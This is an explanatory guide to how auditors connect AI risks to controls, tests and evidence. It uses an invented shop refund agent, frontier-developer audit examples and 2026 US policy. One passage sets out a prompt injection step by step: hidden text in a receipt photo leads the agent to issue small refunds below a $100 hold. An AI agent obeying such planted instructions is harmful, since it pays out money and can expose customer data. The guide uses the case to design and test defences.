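# How auditors link AI risks to control tests and evidence

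## What an audit of an AI system sets out to show

An audit of an AI system is an examination by someone independent of the people who built and run it, and it ends in a signed conclusion about a specific claim. The claim may be about the system (a medical chatbot sends emergencies to a doctor) or the company (it tests every new model before release). The auditor compares what happened with a criterion, a rule, standard or threshold that everyone knows beforehand. The auditor also keeps the evidence so that a colleague can later check whether the conclusion follows from it.

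Accountants have checked companies' books in roughly this way since the nineteenth century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI adds difficulties because the same system can answer the same request differently on two occasions, and its operator may replace the underlying model several times during the audited period.

### The chain from claim to conclusion

Seven things have to connect before an auditor can sign:

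- The claim is the statement that the audit is to support or reject.
- A risk is something that could go wrong and make the claim false.
- A control is a measure, technical or human, meant to prevent the risk from materialising or to detect and correct it.
- A test is what the auditor does to find out whether the control is any good and whether it worked.
- Evidence is the material the auditor gathers in the test, such as log entries, settings, transcripts and approvals.
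- The recorded result is an entry with what the auditor tested, when, on which version, against which threshold, and what came out.
- The conclusion is the auditor's answer to the claim.

In an invented example, a shop's AI agent answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop claims that from July to September 2026 its staff approved large refunds before the money went out. The risk is that a customer talks the agent into paying money the shop does not owe. As a control, the payment system holds every refund above $100 until an employee releases it. There were 2,400 such refunds in the quarter. To test the control, the auditor draws 60 of them at random and checks whether an employee released each one before payment. The evidence is the payment log and the release records. The auditor finds that all 60 were released before payment and files this result with its dates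 and the versions of the agent then in use. The auditor concludes that the control worked as described during the quarter.

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Suppose a customer asks for three refunds of $90 each. The hold never triggers and all 60 of the auditor's cases still pass, but the shop has lost $270 to the trick it was worried about. The control doesn't fully cover the risk, and an auditor who only checks whether employees press the release button will miss this gap. Or suppose that some refunds go through a second payment provider whose transactions never reach the log. Then the auditor drew the 60 cases from an incomplete list of refunds. To help spot such gaps, auditors set out the links in a table called the risk and control matrix.

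### Audit, evaluation and advisory review

People use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all the closely related ways in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models and systems. But which of these took place matters a good deal to someone who has to rely on the outcome.

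A model evaluation is a measurement. An evaluator might send the refund agent 500 manipulative messages in a test environment and find that 10 of them produce a refund that wasn't owed, an attack success rate of 2%. The figure alone does not show whether 2% is acceptable, whether the agent in the test environment was the one customers were talking to in August, or whether the payment hold was switched on at the time. An auditor can use the evaluation as evidence once someone has answered those questions. The evaluation may also measure the wrong thing, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure the right one.

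An advisory review is meant to help management. A consultant looks at the refund process, notices the trick with three small refunds, and recommends a daily limit per customer. The consultant owes the shop good advice but has no duty to its bank or customers. The review need not use a criterion or reach a conclusion that outsiders could rely on.

If the consultant's firm comes back a year later to audit the daily limit, it is reviewing its own work, which codes of ethics for accountants call a self-review threat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of the assessment firm Schellman, similarly argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" when it helped to design the AI developer's controls under review. She also warns that a developer and an evaluator can agree on a narrow examination, and customers may then take a favourable report on a small part of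 the system for an endorsement of the whole.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the confidence that a reader can draw from an independent auditor's conclusion. ISAE 3000, the general international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk, but must still do enough to raise a reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount.

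Readers can tell reasonable from limited assurance by the wording of the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the payment hold operated effectively, in all material respects, from July to September. For limited assurance, the auditor states that, based on the work done, nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the hold did not operate effectively. An auditor who had done very little work could truthfully state the same, so the report has to describe the procedures.

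For limited assurance in the refund example, the auditor might interview the payments manager, read the written procedure and trace a few refunds from start to finish. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also draw a proper sample, inspect the setting that holds refunds above $100, check who could have changed it during the quarter, and confirm that the log is complete.

Neither degree of assurance amounts to certainty. Sixty clean refunds do not prove that the other 2,340 were clean, and an employee may have released refunds without reading them. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either degree. Sampling does have percentages, but they cover only the chance that a sample was unrepresentative, not the chance that a test was badly chosen or a log was falsified. Researchers have proposed separate assurance levels for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

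Confusingly, "reasonable assurance" has a second meaning. In Governance Authority's *Internal Control*, a glossary entry on a compliance website, it describes what a company's controls themselves provide, because no set of controls removes every risk. A manager who uses the term this way means that the controls ought to be good enough, whereas an auditor who gives reasonable assurance has carried out tests.

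### Who runs a control, who challenges it and who audits it

Several groups inside a company deal with the same control, and an auditor needs to know which group a piece of evidence came from. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, classifies these groups in its Three Lines Model.

At the shop, the first line is the employees who release refunds and the engineers who maintain the hold. They run the control, know the most about it, and have the most to lose from a bad result. The second line is a risk or compliance team, whose members don't release refunds but question the people who do. They might ask why the limit is $100, or how one employee released 300 refunds in an hour. The third line is internal audit, which tests everyone else's work, including the compliance team's. It reports to the board or a board committee so that the head of payments cannot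 suppress its findings.

Internal auditors are employees of the company they audit. Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence* defines their independence by where the audit function sits in the company and to whom it reports, and objectivity as the individual auditor's state of mind. A company can therefore set up independent reporting lines and still have an auditor who is too timid to be objective.

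The outside auditor is separate from all three lines and writes for people who cannot look inside the company. Outside auditors can still use internal work, and in the US a standard called AS 2605 has financial auditors consider what internal audit has done when they plan their own tests. But they remain responsible for their conclusion and are to blame if the internal sample turns out to be useless. The company being audited normally chooses and pays them, which can weaken their independence. To limit this, professional rules ban certain relationships, such as owning shares in the client, and provide for outside inspection of auditors' files.

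### Certifying a management system and attesting to controls

Companies that want to assure customers their AI is under control often show them a certificate. The most prominent is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews with which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation decides which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex apply to it and must justify leaving any out. A certification body then examines whether the whole management system conforms to the standard. A certificate usually runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

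ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know and how long an audit should take. This kind of certificate therefore at least has written criteria for who may issue it, and national accreditation bodies can hold certifiers to them.

Such a certificate would give a customer evidence that the shop has an orderly way of spotting risks, such as the refund agent being talked into a refund, and of choosing controls and correcting failures. Certifiers look at evidence from real operations, and one might well pick the payment hold as an example, but the certificate covers the management system. It could properly stay in force even if the hold had failed on one refund in ten during August, as long as the shop noticed, investigated and repaired the failure as its own procedures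 require.

The customer needs an attestation report to support the claim that a particular control worked over a particular period. The familiar model is SOC 2, a type of examination from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly between three and twelve months. The Type 2 report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result, including cases in which the control failed, so a reader can follow most of the chain from claim to conclusion.

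However, a SOC 2 report may leave out AI risks because the company writes its own controls to meet the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. If the shop lists no control against customers who manipulate the agent, a clean report may not cover that risk. One response, which Desai welcomes, is a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical testing every quarter.

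### Who asks for these audits

Corporate customers have long asked software vendors for SOC 2 reports before signing a contract. In 2026, US governments began asking frontier model developers for something similar.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Under this approach, described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

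The federal counterpart, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any hacking the developer did not intend. An internal team should check that the controls operate as intended and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from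 the other three layers.

An internal auditor would recognise this arrangement, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord also set no dates. Those followed on 3 December, when the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out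 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The board committees, if they meet on time, will probably review compliance without an outside conclusion on whether the controls worked. An auditor who starts on 31 December might have judged by the end of January whether the controls are well designed. To test whether they operated, the auditor needs a period when they ran and a standard to judge them by. Many of the controls may be years old, but the minimum standards need not exist until 31 January. If the auditor then wants three months of operation, the test period ends on 30 April 2027.

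The statement's wording is also unclear. It has the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", and that phrase may apply to the auditor as well as to the team. If it does, the auditor's job differs from the one in the accord. An auditor who monitors a model from day to day and reports problems is part of the control, so someone else would have to test whether that monitoring works.

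Desai's main objection is that the accord does not define who qualifies as an independent assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She also doubts that any one profession is ready for the job. Technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither group necessarily has the other's skills. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and methods, and independent quality review. Three days later, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a second commentary by a working auditor, also called for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

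Both sell in the market they want regulated. Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements would keep out some of its cheaper competitors. That is a reason to be cautious about their remedy, especially accreditation. But it does little to weaken their complaint, because neither the four layers Mascellino lists nor the December deadlines include any test of who may call themselves an independent auditor.

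## From risks to controls

To fill in a risk and control matrix, the auditor first decides what the system includes, then lists what could go wrong with it, and only then looks at the controls. The order matters because an auditor who starts from the company's list of controls can justify every control on it without noticing that one is missing.

### Where the system ends

The refund agent includes a language model, a prompt, two tools, and the data it reads, such as orders and the refund policy. The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. One tool looks up orders, and the other requests refunds from the payment system. Employees release large refunds, and engineers edit the prompt. The shop also depends on suppliers: the vendor of the model, the cloud company that runs the shop's software, and at least one payment provider.

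The auditor records which of these fall inside the boundary and who is responsible for each. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), an industry association's catalogue of controls, lists five roles: model providers, providers of platforms that connect models to business systems, application providers, AI customers and cloud providers. The shop is an application provider because it built its agent on someone else's model. Payment providers fit none of the five roles, so an auditor who copied the boundary from the catalogue could easily leave them out, even though the shop's main control over money runs on a payment system.

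Some exclusions are unavoidable. For example, if the auditor has no access to the model vendor, the auditor has to state this in the report. The shop can partly make up for the missing access by testing each new version of the model, but only if the vendor announces new versions.

Financial auditors check their understanding of a process with a walkthrough. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, describes this in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At the shop, the auditor would follow one refund from the customer's first message to the bank statement. The auditor also asks employees about other kinds of transaction, and might learn that refunds to gift cards go through a different payment provider.

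### Writing and rating the risks

The auditor writes each risk as a cause, an event and a harm. "Data leak" is only an event, and it gives a tester little to work with. The refund agent has three main risks:

- Because the agent can look up orders, a customer who types in someone else's order number sees that person's name and address. This exposes the person to fraud or harassment and the shop to legal claims.
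- Because the agent relies on customers' own accounts of what went wrong, it grants refunds that the shop's policy does not allow, and the shop loses money.
- Because the agent reads messages and attachments together with the shop's instructions, it obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in them. It then discloses data or pays out money.

Hidden instructions lead to the same harms as the other two risks, but they should be listed separately because their cause is different. A control that works against a lying customer may do nothing against a doctored attachment.

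Published lists often group several risks under one entry. In KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a guide to illustrative risks and controls, the entry "Unsafe Prompt Engineering" covers leaks of confidential information, malicious code, social engineering and system outages. An auditor would have to separate these into at least four risks before looking for controls.

The next step is to rate each risk, usually by likelihood and impact. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample risk register for a frontier AI developer. Three of its five risks have the top rating of 15: misuse of the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, theft of the model's weights by a state, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Unauthorised internal use of an unreleased model is rated 8. The register also has columns for each risk's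 trend and the date of its last assessment.

In this method, auditors focus on the areas with the highest residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are applied. But a company's low residual rating assumes that its controls work, and an outside auditor on a first visit has not yet tested them. It is safer for that auditor to rate the risk as if there were no controls, then lower the rating if tests show that the controls work.

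### Tracing the path

Gomez and colleagues map the pathways by which a risk could materialise, break a pathway into steps, and mark the points where a control could interrupt it, which a rating doesn't show. Each control point is a candidate for an audit, or an "auditable unit".

Their worked example is the cyberattack. For an outsider to carry one out with a frontier model, the model must have the necessary skill, the developer must release it, the model must answer the attacker's requests, and nobody must notice and react in time. The five auditable units interrupt this sequence at different places:

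| Auditable unit | Level | Control point | What the audit should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of dangerous cyber capabilities | Model | Identifying the capability | Evaluations find the capability before deployment |
| Governance of deployment decisions | Governance | Deciding on release | Decision-makers give cyber risks proper weight |
| Safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful content | Model | Restricting output | The classifier reliably blocks harmful output, even under attack |
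| Monitoring after deployment | System | Detection | Monitoring picks up patterns of misuse in real use |
| Incident response | System | Response | The company can contain and repair confirmed misuse |

Model-level audits directly examine the source of the danger. But they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as attackers find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. A good classifier also doesn't help once a thief has copied the weights and runs the model without it.

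System-level audits are cheaper because IT auditors already know how to test logging and access rights. The findings also stay valid longer. But an auditor could establish that the company would detect a successful jailbreak and still not know how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance-level audits consist mostly of interviews and document reviews. They cost the least and stay valid the longest, but they can fail to reflect what happens in the machines. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but had failed to patch a known vulnerability.

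They conclude that combining all three levels gives the most durable assurance at the highest total cost. These ratings are their own judgement and are not based on cost data, but their sample audit plan gives a sense of scale. It allows 100 working days for the capability evaluation, 100 for the classifier and 80 for incident response. Incident response would probably be the best value of the three, since the same team would also deal with stolen weights or internal misuse.

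The path method works just as well on a small refund. Suppose a customer wants money back for a lamp that arrived intact:

1. The customer uploads a photo of the receipt, on which faint text states that a manager has approved the return.
2. The agent reads this text along with the customer's message.
3. The agent takes the text for an instruction from the shop.
4. The agent requests a refund of $90.
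5. The payment system pays, because the amount is below $100.
6. The customer repeats the trick with another order.

An input filter could stop this at step 2 if it reads images. The hold on large refunds is at step 5 and never triggers. Staff who review suspicious conversations might notice the trick after step 6, if something draws their attention to it. None of the shop's controls addresses step 3.

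### The refund agent's matrix

The shop has four controls besides the $100 hold. The order system shows the agent only the logged-in customer's orders. An input filter scans messages for known forms of manipulation, and customer service staff review the conversations it flags every week. Engineers run a fixed set of test conversations before every change of model or prompt.

The order lookup and the $100 hold are much stronger than instructions in the prompt because they work outside the model. If the shop had instead written "ask a colleague before refunding more than $100" into the prompt, a customer who could talk the agent into a refund could probably also talk it out of asking a colleague. The payment system applies its limit even when a customer has persuaded the agent to give a refund.

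The core of the matrix shows how each control acts on each risk:

| Control | Another customer's data disclosed | Refund outside policy | Hidden instruction obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup tied to login | Prevents | – | Limits the harm |
| Human approval above $100 | – | Prevents, above $100 only | Limits the harm, above $100 only |
| Input filter | – | – | Prevents, for known patterns |
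| Weekly review of flagged conversations | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Test before every change | Stops a worse version | Stops a worse version | Stops a worse version |

Most controls act on several risks, and every risk has several controls. Here, five controls and three risks have 11 links between them. One failure can therefore affect several risks. If the engineers skipped their tests in August, the auditor has to reconsider all three. Other controls can still protect against a risk when one fails, as the order lookup does by keeping a hidden instruction from exposing another customer's address even if the filter fails.

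The auditor reads down each column to look for gaps. No column is empty, but the more dangerous gaps are in columns that look full. "Refund outside policy" has three entries, but only one blocks payments during normal operation, and it applies only above $100. Splitting the risk into large and small refunds shows that the small ones are covered only by a weekly review after the money has gone and a test that runs when something changes. The daily limit per customer that the shop's consultant recommended would add a control for small refunds.

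The entries in a column may also depend on one another. The weekly review covers only conversations the filter flagged, so a hidden instruction that gets past the filter also escapes the review. The two entries in the matrix are therefore a single defence against a new trick. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations to the weekly review would make it more independent of the filter.

The auditor reads along each row to find controls that address no listed risk. Suppose the shop also had a filter for swear words. Its row would be empty, and testing the filter would waste time in this audit. The auditor should still ask why the shop built it, because the reason might be a risk that belongs on the list.

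The rest of the matrix joins each control to an owner, a test and the evidence:

| Control | Owner | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup tied to login | Head of order systems | Log in as one test customer and request another's order | Access settings, log of refused requests |
| Human approval above $100 | Payments manager | Compare release and payment times for a sample of refunds | Payment log, release records, history of the limit |
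| Input filter | Security engineer | Send messages and images with hidden instructions | Filter version, test transcripts |
| Weekly review of flagged conversations | Customer service manager | Check that each review took place and that staff acted on findings | Review notes, list of flagged conversations, follow-up tickets |
| Test before every change | Lead engineer for the agent | Match every change to a completed test | Change log, dated test results, approvals |

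A control's owner is the person who can explain an odd result and get a fault fixed. A blank in the owner column is often an early sign that nobody is running the control.

### Choosing the key controls

Auditors don't have to test every control in the matrix. The PCAOB has them test the controls that matter to their conclusion and lets them skip redundant ones, unless redundancy is itself an objective. They may also skip a control whose failure could not plausibly cause a material error. A detective control can be the key one if it is precise enough to catch the problem in time, because the choice doesn't depend on how a control is labeled.

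The order lookup is the key control against disclosing another customer's data. If it works for every request, the agent never receives another customer's order and so can't disclose it, and a failed weekly review would make little difference. The key control for large refunds is the $100 hold.

Choosing which controls to test is harder for hidden instructions. The filter needs testing because it is the main obstacle to small refunds, although an accountant might regard it as redundant for large ones, which the hold stops anyway. If the shop claims to protect customers with several layers of defence, the auditor should test each layer, because redundancy is part of the claim. AI developers often make such claims because no single filter stops every attack.

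Experienced auditors also get this selection wrong. A PCAOB (2013) staff alert on audits of internal control listed it among the areas where inspectors had frequently found significant deficiencies over the previous three years.

### Ready-made control sets

Several organisations publish lists of AI controls, and these take an auditor to quite different points.

The AI Controls Matrix comes closest to an audit. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a 320-question questionnaire (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It classifies each control by attributes such as type, owner, lifecycle stage and threat. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) presents the accompanying assessment, audit and mapping materials as more important than the extra controls.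 That seems right, since the number of objectives rose by only four.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives audit steps for companies like the shop. For AIS-11, a control on security boundaries for agents, the auditor requests a list of the actions each agent may take and the interfaces it may call, checks that technical measures enforce this list, and inspects the logs for unauthorised actions. These steps would work almost unchanged for the refund agent. The steps for AIS-09, on input validation, are less complete. They cover regular red-team exercises and attacks in several languages and media, but set no limit on how many attacks may get through, so the auditor has to agree on one with the shop.

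*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, offers a shorter list of 42 controls. It maps them to 50 risk scenarios, which gives an auditor a first draft of a matrix. Before the last control was added, the other 41 were linked to an average of 4.1 scenarios each. That makes about 168 links, or between three and four controls per scenario. The paper also describes what evidence a company should be able to produce for each control.

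The links between risks and controls are weaker than they look. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control reduces its risks by more than a negligible amount, but haven't measured the reduction. They drew up the links without a particular use in mind and checked them largely with colleagues. They acknowledge that a company must configure the controls for its own system before anyone can properly audit them.

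The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes outcomes that an organisation should reach, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. Bregkou calls it a risk framework, not a control catalogue. An auditor can take headings from it, and perhaps some criteria for governance, but has to find the controls and write the tests.

All of these catalogues save work. Eisenberg and colleagues began with more than 100 controls and merged them into about 40 because so many overlapped, and every company that starts from scratch has to repeat some of that work. Catalogues also reveal omissions. For example, control AIS-15 in the AI Controls Matrix requires mechanisms for a model to distinguish a user's input from data and from the system's own instructions. The shop lacks this control at step 3 of the lamp fraud.

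But a company that borrows a list of controls can neglect to think about its actual system. Bregkou recommends four steps: identify the AI systems, select the controls that apply, implement them, and assess compliance with the questionnaire. These steps don't include writing down how a particular system could cause harm. A shop could answer all 320 questions honestly and still fall for the trick with three small refunds, because it set the $100 limit itself and no catalogue could include that rule.

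Ready-made lists can also pair risks with controls that don't address them. For example, KPMG pairs the risk of inappropriate changes to an AI system with staff training and policies for selecting algorithms. Neither would stop an engineer from changing the refund agent's prompt without testing the change. KPMG does warn that its list is incomplete and that users must adapt it.

It is better for the auditor to trace the paths before opening the catalogue. The auditor then goes through the catalogue and, for each entry missing from the matrix, either adds it or records why it doesn't apply. This takes longer than using the catalogue as a checklist, but much less time than writing 247 controls from scratch.

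### Why a crosswalk does not show that controls are equivalent

Publishers of control sets often supply crosswalks, tables that pair the entries of one document with those of another. Crosswalks tempt companies to reuse evidence. For example, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could point out that, by Bregkou's count, the standard leaves no gap for 145 of the 247 objectives in the AI Controls Matrix, or 59%. The count for the NIST framework is 18, or 7%.

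Such figures compare texts and are no evidence that any control worked.

Many crosswalks are vague even as comparisons of texts. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's approach to this problem in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They explain that a plain crosswalk records only that two entries are related. If it pairs a control on "Identity Governance" with one on "Account Management", the reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other.

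One of the more precise mapping methods borrows from set theory. The person who makes the mapping chooses among five relationships: A is a subset of B, A is a superset of B, the two are equal, they intersect, or they have nothing in common. They also state whether the comparison concerns the wording, the meaning or the practical result. An auditor can then judge how far evidence for one control supports the other. If control A is a subset of control B in its practical result, good evidence for the whole of B also supports A, while evidence for A leaves part of B untested. If the two only intersect, the auditor has to find out whether the evidence falls in the part they share.

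Entries in two catalogues are rarely equal. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) uses this method to compare the NIST framework with another catalogue. It contains 49 pairs for the framework's opening outcomes, GOVERN 1.0 to 1.7. The two entries intersect in 42 pairs, the NIST outcome is a subset of the other control in seven, and the entries are equal in none. Even two entries about keeping an inventory of AI systems only intersect, presumably because the NIST outcome also requires the company to fund the inventory in line with its risk priorities.

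It's also possible for A to intersect with B, and B with C, when A and C have nothing in common. At the shop, an earlier SOC 2 report might contain a test of employee logins that found no exceptions. One crosswalk could pair that test with a general entry on access control, and a second could pair the same entry with the refund agent's order lookup. The shop would then appear to have evidence for the lookup, although nobody has tested whether the agent will fetch another customer's order.

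## Writing a test for each control

In a risk and control matrix, the test for a control is a short phrase such as "compare release and payment times". Two auditors could follow this phrase at the shop and get different results, because it doesn't specify which refunds to pick, how to treat a missing record or how many late releases to allow. A full test specifies all of this in advance. Before writing one, the auditor should check that the control is worth testing.

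### Why design comes first

A badly designed control can run without error and still not reduce the risk, as with the three $90 refunds that never trigger the hold. Other gaps are harder to spot. If the hold ignores currency, a refund of £90, worth about $120, goes out without being held, so it never appears among the held refunds that an auditor might sample.

The PCAOB separates tests of a control's design from tests of its operation. To test design, the auditor checks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor checks whether the control was operated as prescribed and whether the people operating it had that authority and competence.

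The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Engineers have to rewrite the rule that ignores currencies, and someone should recheck every past refund in pounds. If the rule is sound but a trainee without authority released refunds in August, the shop can keep the rule and fix the access rights.

Testing design first also saves work. If the design fails, no number of clean samples can support the claim, so the auditor can skip sampling, report the gap, and look for another control that covers the risk.

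Most design tests are short. The PCAOB says a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to test a control's design if it includes interviews, observation and a look at the documents. At the shop, the auditor could add five test refunds: one of $99, one of $101, one of £90, and two of $60 for the same order.

The input filter is harder to test than a rule that compares an amount with 100, which anyone can understand by reading it. If the filter is itself a language model, reading its instructions won't reveal which manipulations it catches. The auditor needs an experiment to measure the catch rate, but can check without one whether the filter scans images as well as text, whether every channel passes through it, and whether messages get through unscanned when it times out.

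### What each procedure can prove

Auditors test a control mainly through four procedures. The PCAOB ranks them from least to most evidence ordinarily produced: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

Inquiry means asking people who know about the control. The payments manager might explain that employees compare each large refund with the order before releasing it. This shows what the manager believes, or wants the auditor to believe. Inquiry is the quickest way to learn about exceptions, such as who releases refunds when the usual employee is ill. But under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor can never conclude that a control is effective from staff answers alone. More interviews wouldn't help much, because more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

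To test a control by observation, the auditor sits next to an employee for an hour and watches them release refunds. The evidence covers only that hour, and the employee may be more careful than usual.

Inspection means examining records, documents or settings, and it can cover the whole quarter. However, a release record proves only that someone used a certain login to press the button. The $100 setting in October doesn't show what the setting was in August unless the system keeps a history of changes.

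In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently. For the human approval, the auditor takes the material the employee had, decides whether to release the refund, and compares the result with the employee's decision. Unlike a comparison of timestamps, this can expose an employee who releases every refund.

Reperformance is harder when the control is a model, because the model may block a message today and let the same message through tomorrow. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose defining reproducibility as stable measurements under controlled variation rather than identical outputs. The auditor would then run the same attacks several times and check that the share blocked stays within a stated range.

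Auditors usually combine procedures when they test a control. XRB's *The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2011), the New Zealand edition of the international standard ISA 330, requires them to use other procedures alongside inquiry and to find out who or what applied the control, how it was applied at relevant times, and how consistently.

### The parts of a usable test

A test that a colleague could repeat states the risk, the procedure, the population and period, the evidence, the threshold, what counts as a deviation, and who decides. For two of the shop's controls, it might look like this:

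| Part | Approval of refunds above $100 | Input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A customer talks the agent into a large refund that the shop doesn't owe | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a message or image |
| Procedure | Compare release and payment times; check that the employee had authority | Send 200 attacks (20 variants of each of ten known patterns) and 200 ordinary messages through the filter; check that it scanned every real message |
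| Population and period | All 2,400 refunds above $100 paid from July to September 2026 through any payment provider; 60 drawn at random | Variants of the ten patterns, tried on every filter version in use from July to September; all customer messages in that period |
| Evidence | Payment log, bank statements, release records, list of authorised employees, history of the limit | Filter versions with dates, test transcripts, scan log |
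| Threshold | Tolerable rate of 5% | At least 190 attacks blocked overall and 18 for each pattern; at most four ordinary messages blocked; no real message unscanned |
| Deviation | Payment before release, release without authority, or no release record | An attack that gets through, an ordinary message blocked, or a real message without a scan record |
| Who decides | The lead auditor, after hearing the payments manager | The lead auditor, advised by a security specialist who did not build the filter |

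The test includes bank statements because the payment log may be incomplete. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed changes to ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. The AUASB, its Australian counterpart, summarises them in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the proposal, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, so a log that the shop has merely handed over wouldn't qualify.

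A missing release record counts as a deviation because otherwise the shop could improve its result by losing records. If an employee properly released a refund that the shop didn't owe, that isn't a deviation in this test. The auditor should still note it, because it suggests that the employee isn't reading the cases.

The ordinary messages are in the filter test for a simple reason: a filter that blocks everything would stop all 200 attacks.

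### Justifying the threshold

The threshold is the easiest part of a test to set arbitrarily. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly, but the auditor still has to explain why, for example, 5% is tolerable and 10% isn't.

One way is to work backwards from the harm. Suppose the shop's board decided before the audit that it could bear losses of $5,000 a quarter from failures of these two controls. At a deviation rate of 5%, 120 of the 2,400 large refunds would go out without proper approval. Employees normally refuse about one request in ten, so the shop wouldn't have owed about 12 of the 120. If the average large refund is $180, the loss is about $2,160.

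Suppose the filter blocked 304 real attempts in the quarter. If it catches 95%, there were about 320 attempts and 16 got through. Each could cost up to $100, because the hold catches anything larger, so the loss is at most $1,600. Together the two losses come to $3,760, which is within the limit.

The auditor should write down the assumptions behind these calculations. The first calculation is valid only if unapproved refunds are accidental. Someone who has found a way round the hold will use it for refunds that the shop doesn't owe, so the auditor should fail the control after a single deliberate bypass, whatever the rate. The second calculation is valid only if real attackers use the patterns in the test. A customer can also repeat an attack that works, so the filter has to meet a minimum for each pattern as well as overall.

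For the order lookup, the auditor should insist on a threshold of zero, because customers bear the harm if their addresses are disclosed. The shop can decide how much to risk when only its own money is at stake.

General standards are unlikely to supply these numbers. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and sector standards to set the limits. Until those exist, the auditor and the company have to agree on a threshold before anyone sees the results.

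### Tests for a frontier developer

Gomez and colleagues list example control tests for each phase of a frontier model's life, some of them nearly complete. For the development phase, the auditor verifies cryptographically that the deployed model is the one that underwent the safety evaluation. Any mismatch is a deviation, so there is no threshold to dispute. For data governance, the auditor checks whether the company erased people's personal data within the required time after they asked.

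Other tests on the list require more judgement. Before deployment, the auditor reviews the attacks that succeeded in red-team exercises and checks that the fixes address root causes rather than specific prompts. After deployment, the auditor investigates attacks that the company detected and blocked, to see how well its defences worked.

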